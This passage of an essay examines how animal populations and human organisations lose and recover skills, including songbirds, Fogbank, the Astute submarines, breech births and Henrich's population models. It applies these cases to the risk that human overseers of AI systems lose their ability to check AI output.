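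It is less clear that the young elephants learned anything. Older bulls suppress musth in younger ones by dominating them, which could work without the young males gaining any skill or knowledge. Their behaviour might then get worse again if the older bulls died too soon. The elephants are therefore only weak evidence that elders can restore lost knowledge, although they are good evidence that elders can restore order.

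Aplin and colleagues suggest a closer test, in which conservationists would move some Albert's lyrebirds from large patches of rainforest to small ones, where the birds' songs have become simpler, and see whether the songs recover. They warn that newcomers with a different dialect might not fit in.

### Finches that recovered a normal song without a good teacher

A young zebra finch that never hears an adult male sing still develops a song, but the rhythm is irregular and some syllables drag on or stutter. Fehér, Wang and colleagues tested what happens when such birds are the only teachers in *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch* (2009). They put 13 young males, one at a time, in soundproof chambers with adults that had grown up in isolation.

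The pupils copied their tutors' normal-length syllables almost perfectly but shortened the long ones. One pupil, for example, cut a syllable from 367 milliseconds to 243. If a tutor repeated one syllable through most of his song, his pupil used it less, which made the song more varied. The researchers then used some of the pupils as tutors for a new set of young males, and repeated this for up to five generations. The songs were close to normal after three or four.

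On one score, which combined features of the sound such as how quickly its pitch changed, the isolated birds averaged 1.3 and normal birds −0.4. The first pupils averaged 0.3 and later generations 0.03, so most of the recovery came in the first generation. Fehér and colleagues describe the process with a simple equation:

P(n+1) = G(n+1) + c₀P(n) + E₀(n+1)

P(n) is the song score of generation n. G is the part of a bird's score that comes from its genes, E₀ covers influences other than the tutor, and c₀ measures how closely a pupil follows its tutor. If c₀ were 1, copying errors would pile up and the song would drift without limit. If it is less than 1, the influence of the first tutor's odd song shrinks with each generation and the song settles into the species' normal range. On this account, the finches inherit a bias in how they copy, which can restore the normal song over several generations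 but is too weak for one bird alone to produce it.

The recovery was incomplete, as later generations still differed from normal birds in how long they held a sound, and probably in rhythm. The researchers also let a small colony grow from one isolated male and three females. Its song moved towards normal too, but with a single colony they could judge this only roughly. They did not test whether females like the recovered song as much as a normal one.

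Young birds may make some progress toward normal song even without an adult. *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages* (Fehér, 2016) describes experiments in which young birds that grew up together without adults sang more normally than birds that grew up alone.

Yet young honeyeaters grew up together in zoos for about 25 years without recovering the wild song. One possible reason is that keepers separated them from the adults. In the finch experiment, each generation started from the improved song of the one before, whereas the young honeyeaters had to start almost from scratch every year. Consistent with this explanation, the untutored honeyeaters in the recent experiment sang considerably closer to the wild song than earlier zoo birds had. Appleby and colleagues suggest this may be because keepers had begun to house young birds nearer to adults.

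The two experiments also differed in what the birds had to learn. The finches had to recover only the general features of zebra finch song, and each line of pupils kept versions of its founder's syllables. The honeyeaters had to learn the song of one region. An inherited bias can help birds recover general features, but it is unlikely to contain the exact song of the Blue Mountains or the route from one mountain pasture to another.

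### Which capacities to protect

Aplin and colleagues think that, for most animal traditions, conservationists should protect the capacities to invent or reinvent a behaviour, transmit it and retain it, rather than try to save the tradition itself. This usually means keeping enough animals close together, groups in touch with one another, and enough old animals for the young to learn from. A migration route or a way of making tools may still be worth saving if animals have refined it over many generations. But birdsong keeps changing in healthy populations, and trying to stop the changes could do more harm than good.

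On this view, the honeyeaters' old song might not be worth saving for its own sake. Appleby and colleagues argue that it is, because they think the short song spread when young males could no longer find enough tutors, not through the ordinary change seen in healthy populations. If they are wrong about that, there is less reason to prefer the old song.

The three capacities do not always go together. Bighorn sheep can reinvent migration, but this takes generations, which is too slow for a herd that needs to migrate this year. Zoo honeyeaters were always able to learn the wild song but had no one to learn it from. Reinvention can also go wrong. Greggor and colleagues report that when conservationists released young California condors without adults to learn from, the birds took to perching on power poles, which are dangerous to them.

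Protecting these capacities costs money that conservation projects often lack. Greggor and colleagues advise managers to weigh the cost of each effort against its likely benefit. They suggest that behaviour that helps an animal only once in its life, such as during a drought that comes every few decades, may deserve less priority than behaviour it needs every year. That is reasonable on a small budget, but it gives the least protection to the knowledge that is easiest to lose without anyone noticing.

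Some precautions are easy if people take them early. Aplin and colleagues recommend starting a captive population with older adults where possible, because they have had time to learn what the wild population knows and can teach it to others. The regent honeyeater programme started with nestlings, which had not yet learned a song.

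## What happened when people tried to recover expertise they had lost?

Unlike honeyeaters, people trying to recover a skill can keep records, plan ahead and hire help from abroad. Several organisations have needed to do all three after they stopped doing something difficult, let the people who could do it leave, and then found that they needed it again. Most recovered the skill at least partly, but it often took longer and cost more than they had expected.

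### A warhead material that came out too pure

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. The government later dismantled the production facility and kept only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed new Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the NNSA no longer knew how to make it. Staff had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone with production expertise had retired or left.

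The NNSA disputes this. In a statement included in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denies that it ever lost the recipe but admits that retirements made the work harder. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since an agency can have a recipe that nobody on its staff has ever followed.

The NNSA saw the danger and planned for it in three ways. It would open a new facility early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. The new facility opened about a year late. It was the first manufacturing facility anyone had built at Y-12 in 30 years, so the builders were out of practice too. Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003 when the agency moved the money to other warheads. It resumed in 2004. Staff learned that certain techniques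 strongly affected the product's quality, but they did less of this work than planned.

The agency had dropped the substitute at the start because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests, and computer models could not yet show that a substitute would behave the same way. The agency was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. GAO points out, however, that the agency's own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against thinking "we did it before so we can do it again".

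In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time for the first refurbished warhead that September. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises a Los Alamos National Laboratory article on what went wrong. The new team had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their Fogbank was purer than the original and had too little of an impurity that the warheads needed.

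The old purification method had left some of the impurity behind. This slightly altered the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that alteration. Nobody had documented it, tested for it or controlled it. Modern purification removed too much of the impurity. Once the team understood this, they worked out how much the material needed and added it in a separate step.

This is a harder problem than the one Polanyi described. His cyclist can't explain how she keeps her balance, but she can ride in front of a learner. The original Fogbank workers apparently got the right result without knowing that the impurity mattered, so they could not have told anyone about it. Still, the new team ran into production failures similar to ones the original scientists had noted, and a veteran might have recognised them sooner.

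The NNSA was making usable Fogbank by spring 2008, about eight years after deciding to make it, and finished the first refurbished warhead that September, a year late. GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on fixing production and $23 million on reviving the substitute. The other $24 million paid for a year of standby at the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the warheads. That included keeping its technicians in practice.

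The NNSA says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. Nobody has tested it in a nuclear explosion, because the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992. But the agency now knows something about the material that its original makers did not.

Lost expertise may not have been the only cause of the delay. A commentator at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the audit was at least as much evidence of poor planning and managerial incompetence. GAO found that the year's delay in opening the facility almost exactly matched the year's delay in the programme. But the late opening mattered largely because staff had been counting on that year to relearn the process, and it would probably have done less harm with an experienced team.

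### Submarines after a long gap

Britain had built nuclear submarines for about three decades before it ordered the Astute class in 1997. By then, nobody in the country had designed a new class for almost 20 years. The gap had grown longer because the end of the Cold War led the government to abandon an ambitious design and start again with a cheaper one. RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed the Astute programme for Britain's Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011). Employment at the shipyard in Barrow had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000, and many suppliers of submarine parts had left the business.

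The ministry had also given up much of its own expertise, in this case deliberately. It had previously drawn up the early designs itself and kept about 50 people at the yard to check the work. To save money, it handed responsibility for the design to GEC Marconi, a company that had never designed a submarine, and cut its staff at the yard to four. Officials expected skilled people to move from government to industry, but many retired or changed careers instead. The ministry called its new approach "eyes on, hands off", but it had so little contact with the designers that it could not see how far behind they were.

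Some people in Britain still had relevant skills, but the company's design team, which worked near London, did not include the experienced designers who remained at Barrow. Staff at the Plymouth dockyard, who refuelled and repaired the existing submarines, had no part in the design either. In the United States, Electric Boat was still designing and building nuclear submarines.

At first the company tried to manage without much help from any of them. It relied on new 3D design software, which the ministry expected to save a lot of labour. The software needed extensive adaptation, and few British designers had experience with it. Construction began when very little of the design was complete. Because the contract paid by the amount of pipe and cable installed, the yard put in some that workers later had to rip out. By the time the problems came to light in August 2002, the programme was more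 than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

In 2003 the ministry brought in about 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat. Roughly a dozen worked at Barrow, and the rest from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the software, helped produce the detailed drawings and taught the yard to fit out hull sections while they stood on end. One of them later became the project's director at Barrow. The ministry took back some of the risk and eventually had more than 30 people at the yard again.

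Better drawings caused confusion and delay at first. Barrow's workers were used to drawings with little detail and had relied on experience to decide how to build what was in them. The new drawings specified the steps, and the problems lasted until the workers learned to follow them and the designers adapted the drawings to the workers' needs.

HMS Astute joined the Navy in August 2010, more than 13 years after the contract was signed. An official audit in 2009 estimated that delivery would be 57 months late and that the contract would cost £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, more than the original price. The yard had also lost its knowledge of testing because it had not put the first submarine of a new class through tests for about 17 years. A few months after the launch in 2007, an oil pump failed and damaged the bearings of two turbine generators.

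Britain regained the ability to build nuclear submarines and launched a second Astute boat in January 2011. But several people told RAND that lessons from the first boat were not reaching the later ones.

Nobody can say how much of the delay came from lost skill. RAND also blames the contract, the software, high inflation and repeated changes of ownership. It criticises the ministry for not accounting for the cost of rebuilding skill when it planned the programme, but does not conclude that governments should never allow a gap. Keeping designers busy also costs money.

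### Accountants without their software

A much smaller case is closer to office work with AI. A Finnish IT and financial services company with almost 1,000 employees had used specialised software for more than a decade to account for fixed assets such as equipment. The software calculated how much value each asset lost per year and handled the related tax reporting. In 2015 managers replaced both this software and the company's general accounting system with a single product that lacked this automation. The accountants now had to do the calculations themselves, typically in a spreadsheet, and found they no longer knew how.

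Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, interviewed 16 people at the company and at the software's maker. They call the loss of expertise latent because it had no visible effect while the software was running. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". The maker's consultants still understood the process because their company sold advice on it as well as software. The accountants had to relearn the manual work on the job while still keeping the company's books.

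The interviews began in late 2016, about a year or more after the change. Two accountants who worked on fixed assets were still unhappy about the cumbersome procedures and thought mistakes were likely. Such mistakes could be serious because accountants can be legally responsible for the tax reports they prepare. The company had not fully recovered by then, even though the task was ordinary accounting that many people elsewhere could do.

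*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) explains the loss as a loop. As people rely more on automation, they become complacent and pay less attention to what the software is doing, to maintaining their own competence and to checking the results. Their skill declines, which makes them rely on the software even more. Managers can become complacent too, so they and their staff may both fail to notice the decline.

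The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one company and on people's memories. Nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. Some of them may have joined later and never learned the manual method, which would be never-skilling rather than lost skill. However, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard.

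### Breech births after 2000

Obstetricians, by contrast, lost skill at delivering breech babies vaginally because good evidence led them to stop doing it. Three or four babies in every hundred are breech at the end of pregnancy, meaning they lie bottom or feet first, and delivering them vaginally can require particular manoeuvres to free the arms and head. The Term Breech Trial, published by Mary Hannah and colleagues in 2000, randomly assigned about 2,000 women in 26 countries to a planned caesarean or a planned vaginal birth. The baby died or was seriously harmed in 1.6 percent of the planned caesarean group and 5 percent of the planned vaginal birth group.

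Hospitals reacted at once. In the Netherlands, the share of breech babies born by caesarean rose from about 50 to 80 percent within two months, and deaths among breech babies roughly halved (Rietberg et al., 2005). So giving up vaginal breech delivery may not have been a mistake. But some breech babies arrive too fast for a caesarean, and some women want to avoid the operation, which carries risks for later pregnancies. Trainees now had few chances to learn how to handle these births.

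Doubts about the trial grew over the next few years. Critics argued that some of the clinicians had too little experience of breech births. A follow-up of some of the children at age two found no significant difference in deaths or developmental delay between planned caesarean and planned vaginal birth. In 2006 a large study in France and Belgium, where vaginal breech birth was still common and doctors selected women carefully, found little difference in risk between the two. That year the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists relaxed its advice and said the choice should depend partly on the doctor's experience, which fewer and fewer doctors had.

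Older obstetricians still knew the manoeuvres, as did staff at hospitals that had never stopped. Others have since tried to learn from them and practised on mannequins. In Frankfurt, Frank Louwen's team developed a method in which the mother is upright or on all fours, and clinicians elsewhere have adopted it. The British OptiBreech project has tried small specialist teams, so that the same few people attend most of the breech births and build up experience.

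More than 25 years after the trial, the recovery is still patchy, mainly because staff have too few births to learn from. A hospital without experienced staff has good reason to recommend a caesarean, and each caesarean takes away another chance to learn. The risk that a beginner's mistake could injure a child is also hard to accept.

### Two peoples who learned from outsiders

Polynesians reached Hawaii by sailing thousands of kilometres across open ocean, guided by stars, swells and birds. Voyages between Hawaii and Tahiti stopped centuries before Europeans arrived, for reasons that remain uncertain, and Hawaiians eventually lost the navigators' methods. By the 1970s a few people on small islands in Micronesia still navigated in a similar way. One was Mau Piailug of Satawal, whose grandfather had begun teaching him when he was a small child.

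In 1976 Piailug guided the *Hōkūleʻa*, a double-hulled canoe that the Polynesian Voyaging Society had built, from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments. He had never sailed the route, and the voyage took about a month. It showed that such voyages were possible, but Piailug then went home, and no Hawaiian could repeat it. Nainoa Thompson, a young Hawaiian, began working out the methods for himself, partly in a planetarium. In 1978 the canoe capsized in rough seas, and a crew member, Eddie Aikau, died after paddling off to get help.

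Thompson then asked Piailug to come back and teach. In 1980, after more than a year of training, Thompson navigated to Tahiti and back. Piailug sailed with him on the way out as a safeguard. Producing a Hawaiian navigator had taken four years from the first voyage. In 2007, Piailug initiated five Hawaiians as master navigators.

The knowledge of today's Hawaiian navigators differs somewhat from that of their ancestors. Thompson combined Piailug's teaching with modern astronomy and devised his own star compass, a mental map of where stars rise and set. Navigators can reach their destinations with it, but nobody can check how closely it resembles the old Hawaiian method.

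The Inughuit of north-west Greenland also recovered a lost skill, kayak making, in the form their teachers used. This small, isolated community had no kayaks in the early nineteenth century, although its ancestors had used them. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) relates an account in which an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make them. That date looks too late for the loss of the kayak, because the explorer John Ross met the Inughuit in 1818 and reported that they had no boats. The loss of the elders is still a reasonable explanation, but nobody recorded it at the time.

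The Inughuit had gone without kayaks for more than 40 years when Inuit migrants from Baffin Island arrived in the early 1860s and taught them to build and use kayaks, bows and fish spears again. The new kayaks resembled the wide ones of Baffin Island rather than the slimmer ones of west Greenland. Nobody recorded how long the lessons took. The Inughuit had no way to arrange for teachers to come, and no such visitors reached the people of Tasmania, whom rising seas had cut off for thousands of years.

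### Could people forget how to make nuclear weapons?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that a society might be able to lose a dangerous skill on purpose. They challenge the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb because the physics is in textbooks. They argue that designing a bomb also takes judgment, which designers acquire by working with experienced colleagues and seeing their own designs tested. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, that judgment would die with them, and anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it.

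"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" draws on interviews with staff at the American weapons laboratories and on history. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs in 1945, but did not test its own until 1949. Britain took from 1947 to 1952, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war. Both countries took longer than the original wartime project. This fits Harry Collins's finding that nobody he studied managed to build a laser from written instructions alone.

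However, both countries also had to produce plutonium, which takes years no matter how good the designers are. Later builders would also know that a bomb is possible, and they would have far better computers and more published physics. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that reinventing the bomb might be easier than inventing it was, so they claim only that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented.

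An American experiment in the 1960s suggests how partial that might be. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. After about three years they had a design that experts considered credible. They never had to build it, and Fogbank shows how much can go wrong between a design and a working product. But Fogbank is also evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because a determined government with enough money did manage to make the material again after most of its original makers had gone.

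People can reinvent lost skills, which makes disarmament harder but helps anyone who wants to restore a useful skill. In both cases, recovery is still possible without the experts, but it is slower and more expensive. How much slower depends on what else has survived.

### Why some recoveries were faster

| Case | Who still had the skill | What people tried | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
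| Fogbank | Almost nobody at the agency | Old records, a pilot plant, a new facility | About 8 years | $69 million over budget | Working material, better understood than before |
| Astute submarines | Some British staff, Electric Boat | New software, then American designers | 13 years from contract to service | £1.35 billion over the contract price | Working submarines, with lessons still to absorb |
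| Fixed-asset accounting | The software's maker | Relearning on the job | Incomplete after a year or more | Extra work and risk of errors | Task done by hand, with difficulty |
| Vaginal breech birth | Older doctors, some hospitals | Mannequins, a new method, specialist teams | More than 25 years so far | Some risk to mothers and babies | Patchy |
| Hawaiian navigation | A few Micronesian navigators | Self-study, then a live teacher | 4 years from first voyage | Years of training, one death | Working skill in a new form |
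| Inughuit kayaks | Inuit elsewhere | Teaching by migrants | Unknown | Unknown | Working skill in the teachers' form |

A practising expert from outside seems to help a great deal. Thompson sailed to Tahiti within about two years of asking Piailug to teach him. The Astute programme struggled for six years before Electric Boat arrived and began to make progress afterwards, though the ministry changed the contract and its own role at the same time. The Fogbank team had no outside expert because the process was secret and no other country could lend them one.

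The number of people who must learn also matters. A navigator needs a canoe, a crew and a few years of teaching. Building a submarine takes thousands of workers, plus suppliers and inspectors who have to learn to work together. So a hundred visiting experts could guide the recovery but could not replace the workforce. A team of software reviewers is closer in size to the navigators, but part of what reviewers know is specific to their own codebase, and an outside expert would lack that knowledge.

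Learners also need chances to practise and clear feedback on whether they succeeded. Thompson could practise every clear night, and whether he reached Tahiti would show if his navigation had worked. The Fogbank team could test each batch, but lost practice when the pilot plant stood idle. Obstetricians have the worst conditions of the three. They have few births to attend, and serious harm is so rare that a hospital could do badly for years before its figures showed it. Overseers of a reliable AI system may have a similar problem, since they rarely see a real error and may never learn of the ones they miss.

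Several of these organisations lost time because they did not realise how much they had forgotten. The accountants found out when their software changed, and the British ministry took five years to see how badly the Astute programme was going. Even the NNSA, which had listed Fogbank among its greatest risks, dropped its backup because it had made the material before. Testing what staff could still do would have taken much less time.

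These six cases don't support a statistical conclusion, because they differ in almost every respect and somebody had a reason to write about each one. Auditors examined Fogbank because a warhead was late, and people celebrated the *Hōkūleʻa* because it reached Tahiti. An organisation that gives up on a skill, buys a substitute or changes its requirements may have no reason to report what it could no longer do, so the true success rate is probably lower than these cases suggest.

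GAO's audit includes one such episode. While refurbishing another weapon, the B61 bomb, the NNSA learned from tests that it could not reuse an old plastic part as planned. It spent $11 million on an improved replacement but could not make one that worked, and it no longer made the original plastic. The project would look like a success on a list of completed projects, but it finished on schedule only because the military relaxed a requirement, older bombs were dismantled to supply the original plastic, and the number of weapons to refurbish fell by about two-thirds. The Air Force officer responsible for overseeing the work lacked the expertise to do so and did not pass on serious concerns about the testing.

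## How far do the animal cases apply to human experts?

Herring and software reviewers have little in common, so a lesson from one applies to the other only if they share a mechanism. The strongest version of the argument is that some skills exist only in the individuals who have them, and newcomers can learn them only through contact with those individuals. Every learner copies imperfectly, and when contact fails, newcomers learn something worse or different and pass that on instead. This doesn't depend on the species, so it should hold for any skill that people pass on in the same way, including much of what reviewers know.

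Any of these steps could fail for people, who can store knowledge outside their heads and work things out for themselves. Most organisations that lost a skill and wanted it back recovered it at least partly.

### A model of how skills fade

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich put the argument into a mathematical model. In it, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person they know at some task, such as making nets. Most do worse than the expert, because they see only what the expert does and have to guess the rest. A few do better, through luck or a good experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

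Two numbers describe the copying. The typical copy falls short of the expert by α, and β measures how widely copies vary around that typical result. Henrich assumed that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The average of such a distribution lies βε above its peak, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. The best of N people lies, on average, β(ε + ln N) above the peak, which is β ln N above the average. If everyone copies that best person, the new average is the best person's skill, minus α, plus βε. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is therefore:

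Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The first term is what learners lose when they copy. The second is what they gain by copying the best person available, and it grows with N because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. It also grows with β, because a group whose members all make the same mistakes never produces a lucky improvement.

Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, which gives a critical number of learners:

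N* = exp(α/β − ε)

If α is five times β, N* is about 83 people, and a smaller group will slowly lose the skill. If α is seven times β, N* is about 616, so a fairly modest increase in difficulty requires more than seven times as many learners.

*Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich 2006), a later reply to a critic, gives the example of an archery school. The grandmaster scores 150 on a test, and a typical novice scores about 30 after training, so α, the gap between them, is 120. Henrich sets β, which measures the spread in novices' scores, at 20. With 1,000 novices, the best should score about 180 and become a better grandmaster than the last. With ten, the best should score only about 88, and the school declines. The result is very sensitive to β. If β were 13, even the best of 1,000 novices should score below 150, and the school would need about 5,700 novices to maintain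 its standard.

N is the number of people a learner could choose to copy, so a team of ten reviewers can keep its skills if its members also learn from thousands of programmers elsewhere. But for knowledge of the team's own codebase, N may be no larger than the team.

### Did isolation cost Tasmania its tools?

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians used only about two dozen kinds of tool. People across the strait on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more.

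Some of the difference seems to have arisen after the separation. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools gradually improved over the same period. The model allows for one skill to decline while another improves, because an easy skill needs fewer learners to sustain it than a hard one. Henrich estimated N at about 800, which would mean decline for any skill with α more than about 7.3 times β.

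The anthropologist Dwight Read disagreed, arguing in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs. On this view, people usually lose skills because they change their technology or their way of getting food, and because learning takes time, and a shortage of experts has little to do with it. Whatever happened in Tasmania, this view better describes what AI does to reviewers, who stop tracing faults by hand because a machine does it for them, even if their profession has many people who could teach them.

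Henrich replied that people can't judge whether learning to throw a boomerang is worth the effort if nobody on the island throws one. His point also holds for AI. A company may have sound reasons to let a skill lapse, but once the skill is gone, its managers will find it hard to judge whether those reasons still apply.

Henrich also compared the most complex food-getting tools of different hunter-gatherer peoples by counting their parts. Temperature explained about half the variation. Tasmania scored 7, although its climate predicted about 27. The Tiwi, who lived on islands off northern Australia and believed the mainland was the land of the dead, scored 6 against a predicted 15. The people of Groote Eylandt, another northern island, lived at the same temperature but kept in touch with the mainland, and scored close to the prediction. Henrich would expect this pattern, but a few islands can't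 establish a general rule.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made a more damaging criticism in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They point out that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Tasmanians went on making baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. If this is right, they lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

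Vaesen and colleagues also object that people rarely copy the single best expert. In their simulations, population size made no difference when learners copied only their parents or only the most common behaviour. They add that a group that has lost its best people can compensate by practising more.

The response by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), points to a version of the model in which a share p of learning comes from the best expert and the rest from parents. This multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation by p, so skill changes more slowly but N* stays the same. This version generously assumes that children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. There is decent evidence that people learn from both sources. In several small-scale societies, children learn the basics of hunting from their parents and later learn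 from better hunters.

The response leaves the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, apart from a remark that tools depend on one another. For example, a bow is useless to someone who has forgotten how to make bowstrings.

Comparisons of other societies have not settled whether population size affects toolkits. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found richer and more complex toolkits in larger populations among 40 farming and herding groups. But *Expanding the causal menu* describes surveys of hunter-gatherers in which the risk of food shortages predicted toolkits better than population density did. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, and only two found that population size mattered.

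Henrich and colleagues reply that several of those studies share data and that all the negative ones measure the wrong population. The relevant population is everyone who exchanges knowledge, and many of the groups studied traded with their neighbours and even shared a shell currency. The census figures are also unreliable, with one Californian group put at 360 people in one source and 3,900 in another. These objections are fair, but they make the theory hard to test, because unmeasured contact could explain almost any negative result.

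Laboratory experiments support the model better. Henrich and colleagues describe one by Derex and colleagues (2013), in which groups saw how to make a simple tool that earned little and a complex one that earned more. Small groups were much more likely to lose the complex tool for good. In most similar experiments, larger groups also did better, though one found no effect of group size.

A group can lose a hard skill if it has too few learners, at least in a laboratory, but it is doubtful that this happened in Tasmania. Nobody appears to have measured α or β for overseeing AI, so the model can't be used to calculate a safe size for a team of reviewers. In the model, the risk is greater when learners lose more skill in copying and have fewer skilled people to learn from, so these are the things to worry about.

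### Advantages people have

People can reduce α, the amount of skill learners lose in copying, through teaching and practice, whereas herring can't make their route easier to follow. An experienced reviewer can plant a fault in some code, watch a junior look for it and explain what the junior missed. A small group with good teachers may therefore keep a skill that a larger group without them would lose.

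Adults can also learn. A regent honeyeater that doesn't learn its species' song in its first year will probably sing the wrong song for life, but a programmer can take up fault-finding at 50, so song may be a poor comparison. Recognising danger and finding food are closer to an overseer's skills, and birds can learn them as adults. According to Aplin and colleagues, almost all the studies of songbirds learning about danger used adults, and there is no evidence that birds have to be young to learn to forage.

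Young honeyeaters learned nothing from recordings alone, but people can learn from things others leave behind. Henrich and colleagues mention a weaving technique that Tongans lost after contact with Europeans, and that weavers have begun to reconstruct from a tattered specimen in a museum. A weaving is easier to learn from than most of what reviewers do because it shows how the threads cross, while an approved software change need not show what the reviewer considered and rejected.

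People's greatest advantage over other animals may be that they can know they have lost a skill and set out to recover it. They can run experiments, hire a teacher from another country, and pool what separate groups know. In the computer model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, groups that had developed separately produced additional innovations when migrants brought their skills together. Two companies could combine their skills in a similar way by exchanging reviewers, if they trusted each other enough.

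### Disadvantages overseers have

All of these advantages depend on people wanting the skill, and AI weakens that motive. A honeyeater always needs a song to attract a mate, and an elephant in a drought has to find water itself, but human reviewers can leave the work to their analysis service.

An appendix to Henrich's 2004 paper helps to explain why this is so harmful. It covers the case in which learners can see how successful people are but not the skill behind their success. The average level of a hidden skill y then changes by:

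Δy = λρVar(y) + E(fΔy)

Here λ is how much the skill contributes to visible success, ρ is how strongly success attracts learners, and Var(y) is how much people differ in the skill. The last term is the average gain or loss in copying, with more weight on the people who are copied most. For a hard skill, it is normally a loss.

While the analysis service is working, reviewers who could find faults without it get much the same results as those who couldn't, so λ is close to zero. Newcomers then can't tell whom to learn from. The first term disappears, and only the loss in copying remains. Hiring more experts would not help much, because newcomers still couldn't recognize them. Henrich's original equation avoids this problem by assuming that everyone can identify the best person.

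Overseers of a reliable AI system also get little feedback. The nearest animal comparison is with birds that live without predators. Aplin and colleagues report that such birds, whether in captivity or on islands, can quickly lose their knowledge of danger. Training can restore it, but sometimes only if the danger seems real. When conservationists prepared houbara bustards for release by playing alarm calls in the presence of a predator, the birds stayed wary afterwards only if a live fox had threatened them. This is weak evidence about people because it involves one species learning about one predator, but it raises the question of whether a reviewer would learn much from a drill that didn't seem real.

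Finally, the overseer's task keeps changing. The spawning grounds at Møre are where they were a century ago, so a herring that found them again would have recovered exactly what the population had lost. Each new AI model may make different mistakes from the last, so a person who regained the skill of checking an old model would find it partly out of date. Harry Collins had the same problem with gravitational-wave physics after he stopped going to most of the conferences. Rapid change also makes old expertise less valuable, so some losses matter less than they would in a stable trade.

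### Which skills would people rediscover?

Zebra finches recovered a nearly normal song in a few generations, while bighorn sheep on new ranges needed decades to learn where to migrate. The difference depends on how much of the skill the learner already has. Reed warblers, for example, learned to mob a cuckoo after watching other birds do it, but did not learn to mob a harmless parrot.

People have general knowledge, can reason, and work with materials that behave the same way for everyone, so they should be able to rediscover any method that follows from these. A rough test of whether a method can be rediscovered is whether groups have arrived at it independently. Programmers who had never met an expert would probably still learn to reproduce a failure, change one thing at a time and see what happens.

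They would not so easily rediscover details that accumulated through many people's accidents and experiments. Henrich relates, from the work of the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, that people in the Banks Islands in the Pacific lost the skill of making canoes and went without them for a time. By the mid-nineteenth century, people on the largest island had gradually begun to make canoes again, but these were cruder and could not travel beyond the local islands. The islanders had recovered the general idea of a canoe without the details that make one safe on the open sea. The Fogbank team similarly got most of the process right but missed one impurity.

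Most oversight work involves both kinds of skill. Nobody seems to have tested which parts people would recover unaided, so the division below is only a plausible guess:

| Task | What capable newcomers would probably work out | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault in code | How to narrow down the cause | Which odd design choices are there for a reason |
| Supervising an agent | That irreversible actions need a closer look | Which harmless-looking steps tend to precede trouble |
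| Checking a medical image | That they should search all of it | What the rarest and faintest abnormalities look like |
| Deciding whether to halt a system | That severe harm justifies a delay | Whose warnings have been right before |

Newcomers still need time and feedback to learn the items in the middle column. The items in the right column are more dangerous to lose, because people who have never heard of a problem won't look for it. Some of these details are specific to one AI model and will soon be useless, but others concern the codebase, the patients or the organisation and may matter for decades.

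One person's rediscovery of a skill is also not enough to preserve it. In Henrich's model, a good technique that individuals keep reinventing will still disappear each time if too few people can copy it well. An engineer who relearns on her own how to trace faults may take the skill with her when she leaves.

### What carries over from animals to people

A group can do well for a long time after it stops passing on a skill it will later need, as the Finnish accountants found when their software changed. This is the inference from the animal cases that holds best for people. The warning is stronger for people than for animals, because elephants need a long run of ordinary years to get by without the skill, while reviewers need only a working analysis service.

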